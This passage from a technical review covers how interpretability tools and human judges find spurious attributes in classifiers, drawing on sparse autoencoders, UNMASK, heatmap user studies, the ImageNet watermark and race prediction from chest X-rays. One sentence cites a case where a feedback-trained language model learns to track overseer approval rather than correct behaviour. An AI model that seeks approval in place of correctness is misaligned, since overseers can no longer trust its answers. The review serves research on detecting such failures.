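|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed after reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 single neurons removed using labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

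For the fourth row, the team used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these features gave the same accuracy on profession as removing the features chosen by reading, but a lower worst-group accuracy. The team also tried reading single neurons, but gave up on that comparison because almost none of the neurons made sense to them.

No method could have identified the core feature from the labelled biographies alone. The researchers also used their knowledge of what nurses and professors do, and a general text collection that showed them each feature in other contexts. As in Salient ImageNet, people judged internal features instead of individual examples, so they had only 67 items to read.

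However, the researchers made the judgements themselves, and they had built the training set around gender. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise in text because pronouns indicate it. Marks and colleagues mention a more worrying case, in which a language model learns from human feedback and "overseer approval" predicts the training reward as well as good behaviour does. A person reading that model's features might find it very hard to tell a feature for correct answers from a feature for answers that people would approve of.

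### Benchmarks that start from the labels

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the biographies experiment into an automatic score and used it, along with other measures, to compare more than 200 sparse autoencoders. The program uses labels for the spurious attribute to pick 5 to 500 features, switches them off, and measures how much the classifier improves on the intended task. This tests whether a small set of features captures an attribute that someone has already named, but not whether a reader would have discovered the attribute.

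In most designs, autoencoders with more features did worse on this test. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that as the number of features grows, a single concept splits into several narrower features. If so, a person would have to find all of them.

A feature can also have gaps. One that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%, because other features activate on those instead. Someone who reads only the passages that activate it will see a consistent pattern and miss the exceptions.

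In another of the benchmark's measures, a language model names a feature by reading passages that activate it and writing a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages will activate the feature. This is a reasonable check on the name and could save a person a lot of reading, but it doesn't test whether the feature is relevant to a particular task.

### Concept circuits in image classifiers

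*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* applies a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to vision transformers, a common type of image model. Like a sparse autoencoder, it breaks the model's activity into sparse features. It also learns how features in earlier layers contribute to later ones, so researchers can draw a circuit, a diagram of concepts and the connections between them. The strength of the connection from concept $s$ to concept $t$ is

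$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(\text{both active})\times w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ comes from the transcoder's learned weights. The first factor reduces connections between concepts that rarely occur together. To check that the connections matter, the researchers disabled the ten concepts with the strongest connections for each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, whereas disabling random concepts did no harm.

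The paper's rule for flagging spurious concepts uses these connections to find candidates automatically, but a person still has to look at the images that activate a concept to identify it as graffiti or a bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both shortcuts, so the examples show only that the rule can recover known ones, which is weaker evidence than finding a new one.

A second experiment used the circuits to correct a classifier trained on Waterbirds. The researchers computed one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They kept the concepts that appeared in both circuits, which should describe the birds, and disabled the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. An earlier method, in which a person picks out concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest",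 reached 60% on waterbirds on land. Someone had to sort the images by background before the circuits could be computed, so this experiment doesn't test discovery either.

### UNMASK: patterns written as code

For text, a language model can write each candidate attribute as a short piece of code that can be run on every example. *UNMASK* does this for MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that it classifies as unnecessary for the task, such as a negation word in the second sentence. Other steps repair faulty code and merge duplicates, which reduced 625 candidates to 172.

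Statistical tests then select patterns that are associated with a label, and each association must also hold in a separate part of the data. One measure of association is the odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. After further filtering for redundancy and usefulness, ten patterns remained.

The pipeline next tests whether a trained classifier relies on each pattern. A language model rewrites an example $x$ into a version $x'$ that lacks the pattern but keeps the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label $y_k$:

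$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x')-p(y_k\mid x)$$

A pattern passes if the average fall in this probability is statistically significant and larger than a set amount. Of the ten patterns, nine passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, both widely used language models. The table shows four of these patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (percentage points) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
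| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last pattern has the highest odds ratio but failed for both models, possibly because there were too few examples to test. It appears in only 1% of contradictions, and the average change for BERT was still 7.4 points. The paper instead interprets the failure as a case where a pattern correlates with the label but the models don't rely on it.

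In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. But a rewrite can't hold everything else constant, and when an example contains several patterns, the language model removes them together. The measured effect may therefore overstate what any single pattern contributes.

The names can be useful without hand-made group labels. In a collection of online comments, the pipeline's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female". The researchers used the code to divide the training comments into groups, then retrained the last layer of BERT on a balanced sample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier paper reported using hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults and none of the identity groups.

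### Who decides that a pattern is spurious?

*UNMASK* automates more of the judgement than the other methods do, by asking the language model for patterns that the task doesn't require. But for film reviews, the model proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which are clearly relevant to whether a review is positive. The causal check rejected all 13 patterns it could test on two review collections. This makes sense, since a rewrite that drops "terrible" but keeps the negative opinion shouldn't change the classifier's answer much.

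The check helped less with the online comments. All ten patterns passed, and the largest effect, a fall of 66.8 percentage points in BERT's probability of "toxic", came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic. The check shows that the classifier responds to these words, but a person has to decide that it should respond to "idiot" and not to the name of a religion.

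This is still much less work than looking through the data. Someone who knows the task could probably judge ten patterns in a few minutes. The tools extend recognition by eye to collections that nobody has time to browse, and they can find attributes that a tired or hurried viewer would miss, but a person can only judge the attributes that the tools list.

### What never reaches the list

Each method can only propose attributes within its vocabulary. For captions, that vocabulary is whatever appears in the captions, which can include things that people overlook. One of SPELUNKA's example captions describes a man "in front of a blurry background", so captions might sometimes include a blur like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, but probably not one too slight to look unusual. Captions also can't describe a signal that nobody has words for.

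Sparse autoencoders can miss a shortcut because their features don't capture all of the model's activity. In the biographies experiment, the leftover term $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1–15% of the variation in that activity, and a shortcut in this term has no feature for anyone to read. A feature with a large effect can also make no sense to the reader, who must then risk either leaving a shortcut in place or removing something the classifier needs.

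*UNMASK* can find only patterns that fit into a short expression of code, which excludes topic and style. The paper also reports a search of RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. The paper notes that the data may contain no surface pattern of this kind, or may contain one that the code can't express.

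## How often do people miss an attribute they have not been told about?

In small experiments with planted attributes, roughly half of the participants missed an attribute they could see. More than half of the students in the wolf and husky study overlooked the snow at first. *Two4Two* (2021) reports similar rates for computer-generated pictures of two abstract animals. The model in that study relied on the position of the animals' arms but also on their colour and rotation. Of 30 participants, 83% recognised that the model used arm position, but only 43% identified colour and 47% rotation.

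These rates depend on the design, because the researchers wanted attributes subtle enough to make a hard test for explanation methods. The participants also seem to have judged a set of named attributes, and might well have done worse if they had needed to think of colour themselves. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) describes a pilot in which 50 people, shown the same kind of pictures, also struggled to find both planted attributes.

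### The hospital tag, the stripes and the blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested directly whether explanations expose an attribute that the user doesn't know about. They used three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur in the background. They measured a model's reliance on the attribute with the switching test described earlier, whose result they call a spurious score:

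$$SC=P\big(f(x\ \text{with the attribute added})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class that had the attribute in training. The researchers called a model defective if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three attributes. They therefore knew which models an explanation should show to be defective.

They first tested heatmaps, using an index of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and two random ones score far below 0.1. They made three comparisons:

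- **Known signal.** The image contains the attribute, and the defective model's heatmap is compared with an ideal one that marks only the attribute. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal.** The image doesn't contain the attribute, and the comparison is between the defective model's heatmap and a sound model's. A high score is bad, because the defective model looks normal.
- **False alarm.** The comparison is again between the two models, but the image contains the attribute. A high score is bad, because a viewer would suspect the sound model too.

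The table shows results for hand X-rays with two of the four heatmap methods. SmoothGrad averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals when passing them back through the network.

| Comparison | SmoothGrad, tag | SmoothGrad, blur | Guided backpropagation, tag | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
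| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad both marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but neither marked the blur. Guided backpropagation marked a known tag best, but without the tag, its heatmaps for defective and sound models looked much alike. SmoothGrad's low scores for the unknown signal seem more encouraging because they mean that its heatmaps for the two models differed. But an engineer who receives only the finished model has no sound copy to compare it with, and an odd heatmap of an untagged hand doesn't suggest a hospital tag.

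The other two kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. One is the concept score, which measures how strongly a model's prediction of a class depends on a property the user illustrates with example images. These scores exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores didn't differ significantly between defective and sound models.

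The third kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. To find the tag this way, someone has to pick a tagged test image and notice that the top-ranked training images have tags too. The share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image could be falsely reassuring. A high share normally suggests that a model has learned sensible features, but the share rose when the model relied on the planted attribute.

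Adebayo and colleagues also tried to find candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The blur is subtle rather than "non-visible", because a person who compares a blurred background with the original can see the difference. Viewers can easily overlook it because backgrounds are often out of focus anyway, but the experiment doesn't show that people who know about the blur can't detect it. It shows that heatmaps and concept scores handle the blur badly, which is a limit of those tools rather than of human eyesight.

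### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images, or just the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

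| Participants saw | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation gave the defective model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. A warning alone didn't lower the rating, which was still 4 among people who saw only predictions. The median fell below 3 only in the group that had both a warning and concept scores.

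The study is good evidence that these explanations rarely lead people who haven't been warned to reject a defective model, but its ratings don't show how many people noticed the attribute. Someone can give a 3 because a heatmap looks untidy, and the training images lowered the median rating just as much for the model without the defect as for the one with it.

### False alarms

An explanation can also make people suspect an attribute that the model doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely models' heatmaps of tagged dog pictures matched an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. With the simplest gradient method, sound models scored 0.76, while models that relied on the tag scored 0.71. With the other three methods, the models that relied on the tag scored higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. One possible reason is that heatmaps may mark a tag's sharp edges whether or not those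 edges affect the model's answer. Concept scores didn't wrongly suggest that sound models used the tag.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, measured how often people raise false alarms. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants knew about the border and had to use an explanation to judge whether it had affected the prediction. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

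| Explanation | Correctly said the border mattered | Correctly said it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients heatmaps | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Concept relevance propagation, the team's own method, makes a separate heatmap for each internal feature of the network and adds example images in which that feature mattered most, so viewers learn what the model responded to as well as where. Even so, participants who saw its output wrongly said the border mattered in about 27% of the cases where it had no effect, compared with 47% for Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method. Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance but were the most confident, at about 77%, so a viewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an attribute matters.

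*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) proposes a stricter test for false alarms, which adds a feature that correlates with the right answer only in the test data. The model can't have learned this correlation, so any explanation of its answers based on the feature must be wrong.

### The watermark in ImageNet

Experiments with planted attributes don't show how long people would overlook a real one. The "carton" class of ImageNet provides one answer. Many of its training pictures have Chinese characters across the middle that name a carton factory or a contact person. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that 42 of 100 randomly chosen carton pictures had this watermark. ImageNet dates from 2009 and is one of the most heavily used datasets in computer vision.

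*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) presents the watermark as a new discovery, but *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* had already identified it with clustered heatmaps. Even then, the dataset had been in use for about ten years.

To measure its effect, Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, on every image in ImageNet's validation set. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. On cartons, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 40 points. The wording differed from that of the original watermarks, so the models were responding more to the presence of such writing than to the particular words.

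Testing on the ordinary validation set couldn't have revealed this directly, because none of its carton pictures has the watermark. ResNet-50's low accuracy on cartons, 48% compared with 76% on all images, was a clue, but many classes are hard for reasons unrelated to spurious attributes.

More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. CLIP, the vision-language model used in several of the naming methods, was trained on hundreds of millions of web images and not specifically on ImageNet, yet the watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train it, which probably explains the increase.

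The effect extends beyond cartons. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added random strings of characters to 998 images and measured how well each class score separated the marked images from the originals. Across 20 networks, the classes that responded most to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin letters mostly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable cue. In one network, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters.

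A model can be sensitive to a watermark without its prediction depending on it. Achtibat and colleagues traced a prediction of "safe" to internal features that detect white strokes, and found that switching these off lowered the model's confidence but wasn't decisive for the answer. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and screws, in a thin white font that is sometimes hard to see. Detecting white strokes also helps the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing this ability everywhere could do harm.

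### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

People who find one spurious attribute can wrongly conclude that it is the only one. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when there are two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, 95% of the cars have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

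The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both of these cues were misleading, compared with accuracy on data like the training set. The methods in the last four rows use group inference, with a first model trained for one or two epochs.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
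| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Each method reduced reliance on one cue and increased reliance on the other. With group inference, the outcome depended on when the first model stopped training. After one epoch of ordinary training, the network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Errors collected after one epoch therefore mostly reflect the background, while errors collected later also reflect the object. All the methods in the table did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading.

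The same thing happened on ImageNet. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Li and colleagues' method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines their outputs. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three falls to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But someone has to specify which kinds of shortcut to expect, so the method can't help with an attribute that nobody has noticed.

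### Do people describe discovered groups correctly?

Slice discovery algorithms sort a model's errors into groups, called slices, and a person then describes what each group has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether those descriptions are true. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs and ran two of these algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on pictures of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they showed people random errors.

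Fifteen computer science students with some machine-learning experience each saw 12 slices, with 20 pictures per slice. For each one, they wrote down a group on which they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for new pictures that matched each description and counted a hypothesis as correct if

$$\text{accuracy on the whole class}-\text{accuracy on the described group}>0.2$$

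They found enough matching pictures to test 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the pictures | Hypotheses that were correct | Pictures that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The percentages have standard errors of 7 or 8 points, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. A hypothesis could also fail this test even if the model did somewhat worse on the group, because the difference had to exceed 20 points.

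More surprisingly, hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the slice was convincing. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a slice fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms select for pictures the model gets wrong. Suppose a model detects the train in 70% of all train photographs, and also in 70% of the 200 that contain snow. An algorithm could still fill a slice with 20 of the 60 snowy failures. Anyone looking at that slice would blame the snow, because they wouldn't see the 140 snowy photographs in which the model detected the train.

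People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants examined each slice, and they all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices and three different descriptions for 30%. Everyone recognised "broccoli on pizza", but other slices lacked such an obvious theme. Johnson and colleagues say this contradicts the assumption that users will "know it when they see it".

The study concerns groups where a model does badly, which may not involve a spurious attribute. But people who inspect clusters for shortcuts face the same task, and these results suggest they should expect many false alarms.

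Newer evaluations have measured other things. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners to compare its slices with those of an earlier version, and all four preferred the new ones on every criterion. The sample is very small, and a preference doesn't show that anyone's hypothesis was right. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores its slices by how closely each matches a single known type of error. This is a useful check on the algorithm, but it doesn't test the person who has to describe the slice.

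### Why people miss an attribute

People sometimes miss an attribute because none of the examples they see contain it. A heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture, and someone who examined only ImageNet's validation set would never have seen a watermarked carton. *GH-ESD* (2025), which describes another slice discovery method, acknowledges that statistical analysis may miss types of failure that are rare in the evaluation data.

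Other people see the attribute but have no reason to consider it. Concept scores are the clearest example, because the method can't test for a tag until someone suggests it. The user study instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explain the wolf and snow example before asking participants to mark spurious concepts. This makes sense if the aim is to repair a model, but it means participants already know what kind of thing to look for.

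People may also miss an attribute because they don't look closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), researchers hid an attention test inside the explanations, and 87% of the participants shown it failed. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the test too well, since even people who glanced at an explanation for a few seconds took the task seriously. A spurious attribute may be just as hard to notice.

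An explanation can also direct attention to the wrong place, as the heatmaps did with the blur. This may be worse than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 participants learned to predict a classifier's answers. Those who saw uninformative explanations while learning did worse than those who saw none.

Finally, a viewer may notice a pattern but find an innocent reason for it. An engineer who sees a heatmap over a hospital tag might assume that the model is checking which hand the X-ray shows. This is hard to measure because people who dismiss a pattern may never mention it, but there is indirect evidence. *HIVE* (2021) found that people who saw explanations tended to believe a model's predictions even when the predictions were wrong. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that additional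 material, such as accuracy statistics, makes people more willing to accept a model that discriminates by race or gender.

### Better explanations and ways to check a suspicion

Explanations can still help despite these failures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) returned to wolves and huskies with a biased classifier and had people learn to predict its answers. Three heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, helped significantly more than training without explanations. A person who can predict the classifier's answers has probably picked up something about the shortcut, though they may not be able to name the snow.

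Presentation also affects how much bias people perceive. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five tools for visualising explanations of biased models. People who understood a visualisation better perceived more bias and trusted the model less, and redesigning the visualisations to be clearer also increased perceived bias and reduced trust. In the border experiment, by contrast, participants rated concept relevance propagation the least clear of the methods, although they answered most accurately with it. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew about the border beforehand, so the result doesn't show that the method would help people discover an unexpected attribute.

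Once someone suspects an attribute, checking it is much easier. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that tries to find every example matching a description, such as "photographs with snow", including the ones the model got right. This addresses the problem Johnson and colleagues found in slices made up mostly of errors. They also suggest showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis.

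*UNMASK* does something similar for text before it starts rewriting examples. It selects those that contain a suspected pattern but have a different label from the one the pattern suggests, and measures how often the classifier predicts the suggested label anyway:

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=y_k\mid \text{pattern present},\ y\neq y_k)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ is the true label and $y_k$ is the label the pattern suggests. If this rate isn't significantly higher than the rate for examples without the pattern, the program drops the pattern. The check doesn't need edited examples, but it does need examples in which the pattern is misleading, and a strongly biased collection lacks these.

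Adding or removing the attribute gives more direct evidence, as Li and colleagues showed with the watermark. But someone has to decide what to change, and Steinmann and colleagues point out that this usually takes knowledge of the field. In a COVID-19 study they describe, radiologists first used heatmaps to judge whether a model was relying on features such as arrows, image borders and left-right markers. The researchers then generated altered X-rays to highlight which features were relevant and which were spurious.

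## What happens when no person can perceive the attribute?

Heatmaps, captions and lists of patterns all depend on someone recognising what they show, so they fail when people cannot perceive the attribute. The best-documented example is race in medical images. Gichoya and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict from a chest X-ray whether the patient had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used three American collections covering about 209,000 patients. The AUC for telling each group from the other two was between 0.97 and 0.99. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still reached 0.91 to 0.98.

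Race here is self-reported, and the researchers treat it as a social category rather than a biological one. Networks could also predict it from other kinds of images. They distinguished Black from White patients with scores of 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.91 on neck X-rays, 0.87 on hand X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. The mammogram score may understate the signal, since *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports 0.95 with different images.

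There is much less evidence about people. Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit" belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible, but none of the experiments they list asked radiologists to guess a patient's race. Radiologists have no reason to practise this, so with training they might do somewhat better than chance, though it would be surprising if they came near 0.97.

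An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the training method lowered the score, because the network was first trained on other collections and then only its last layers were adjusted. The sample was also small, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.79.

### Ruling out the visible explanations

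Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from a proposed factor alone, such as the patient's body mass index. They also removed the factor from the images or held it constant, and checked whether networks could still predict race. The table gives the AUC for both tests.

| Candidate | Candidate alone | Images with the candidate removed or held constant |
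|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within groups of similar body mass |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 among patients with no recorded finding |
| Bone and other bright areas | – | 0.960 and 0.945 for Black patients in two collections |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

Neither body mass nor disease explained the networks' performance. A radiologist could have perceived either one, since X-rays show roughly how heavy a patient is and can show signs of disease. Some heart conditions are more common among Black patients, so a network might have used the signs of those conditions, but the networks did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed nothing abnormal.

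After training on data in which the diseases were equally distributed, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing the data probably meant discarding many images, which could explain the drop, but disease may also contribute.

Bone density is another possible signal, because earlier studies found that it was higher on average in Black patients. The researchers capped pixel brightness at 60% of the maximum, which made the brightest parts of the skeleton uniform, and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks did almost as well as the earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check whether some bone was still visible.

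These tests show that none of the candidates is sufficient, and that networks can manage without several of them. They don't show that the original networks ignored them. Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and some simple arithmetic shows how this might work. Suppose a cue has a bell-shaped distribution in each of two groups, with the same spread and with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

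$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d_{\text{combined}}=\sqrt{k}\,d$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $k$ is the number of independent cues of equal strength. A cue with an AUC of 0.60 is nearly useless alone, but about 55 of them together would reach 0.97. Real cues overlap, so a network would need more of them. Someone who checked them one at a time would probably dismiss every one.

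### No single place to look

The researchers next tried to find where in the image the signal lies. They began with levels of detail rather than regions. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). A filter then keeps only some of them:

$$\hat x_{\text{low}}(u,v)=\hat x(u,v)\,\mathbf 1[r\le d/2],\qquad \hat x_{\text{high}}(u,v)=\hat x(u,v)\,\mathbf 1[r>d/2]$$

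Here $\hat x(u,v)$ describes one wave pattern, $d$ is the diameter of the filter, and $r$ is the pattern's distance from the centre of the frequency plot, where the broadest patterns lie. With only the low frequencies, performance didn't drop sharply until the diameter was down to about 10, when the pictures were badly blurred. With only the high frequencies, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100. At that diameter, neither the radiologists nor the other researchers could tell that the pictures were X-rays.

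So there is no particular level of detail that a person should inspect. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that even a narrow band of fine detail, with diameters from 125 to 150, gave an AUC of 0.75 for White patients.

Shrinking the images had a similar outcome. In the preprint, the AUC was at least 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels, 0.78–0.79 at 32 × 32 and still 0.63–0.66 at 4 × 4. A 4 × 4 image is just 16 grey squares. People can see all 16, but they don't know how slight differences between the squares relate to race.

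To test individual regions, Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into a grid of nine equal parts. Removing any one part left the AUC at 0.90–0.91, measured for White patients against everyone else. They then trained networks on a single part, enlarged to the size of the whole image:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

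Gichoya and colleagues say that one ninth of the image is usually almost as good as the whole. This fits the top row but somewhat overstates the results for the other two. No single part is necessary, and most are fairly informative by themselves. The top centre also did slightly better than either corner, which is evidence against the lettering and markers in the corners of X-rays as an explanation.

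The lungs didn't explain the result either. In the preprint, a network tested on the lungs alone reached AUCs of 0.68–0.74, compared with 0.85–0.87 on everything except the lungs. A radiologist looking for disease would mostly study the part of the image that is less informative about the attribute.

Heatmaps didn't reveal a consistent location, and five radiologists who examined them found no anatomical structure that stood out. The researchers then covered the marked area with a rectangle large enough to hide every strongly marked pixel. The AUC fell, so the area contributed, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above in the published version. The preprint's table shows a drop from 0.93–0.94 to 0.79–0.88. A heatmap is most useful when covering the marked region removes the cue, as it would with the snow behind a wolf. When many regions carry the same information, a heatmap may mark one of them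 and mislead a viewer about where the problem is.

### Partial explanations

Several later studies have explained part of the signal. Hospitals may image patients of different races differently. Gichoya and colleagues thought this was not enough to explain the signal, because networks did about as well when they learned from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. However, Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter that found that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute heavily to it.

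A radiologist can generally recognise the view, but she can't see from one X-ray that the view correlates with race. Suppose 60% of one group's X-rays and 40% of another's use the same view. The view alone would then predict race with an AUC of 0.60, but someone could read X-rays for years without noticing the difference, particularly since radiologists don't usually know a patient's race. Finding the correlation requires counting how often the view occurs in each group.

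#### Counting shades of grey

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed the structure of the image altogether. For each X-ray $x$, they counted how many pixels had each shade of grey $v$ from 1 to 255, and gave a program only the percentages:

$$h_v(x)=100\times\frac{\text{number of pixels with shade }v}{\text{number of pixels}}$$

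Shuffling the pixels at random would leave these 255 numbers unchanged. The best reported result is an AUC of 0.77 for telling Black patients from everyone else, using a method that combines many decision trees. That figure is out of line with the others and may have been swapped with the method's accuracy. The method is listed with an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUC of 77.2%, while a neural network with the same data had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 68.4%. For telling Black from White patients, the tree methods scored between 0.61 and 0.74, depending on the hospital, so grey levels do carry some information about race.

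On average, Black patients' X-rays had more dark pixels, in a range that seems to correspond to background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs. They had fewer pixels in a bright range associated with bone and some organs. Tissues overlap in an X-ray, so no shade corresponds to only one kind of tissue. Body build also affects the pixel counts.

Burns and colleagues also checked whether the equipment could explain the results. They used X-rays from a single scanner model and held the voltage and exposure roughly constant, and networks that saw the full images still had an AUC of 0.99. Differences in those factors therefore can't be the main explanation in that collection, though they don't list view position among the factors they controlled.

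A graph of the averages clearly shows one curve for each group. But averages over thousands of X-rays don't enable anyone to classify one patient, and an AUC of about 0.7 means the groups overlap heavily. Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear whether networks given full images use grey levels at all.

#### Better heatmaps

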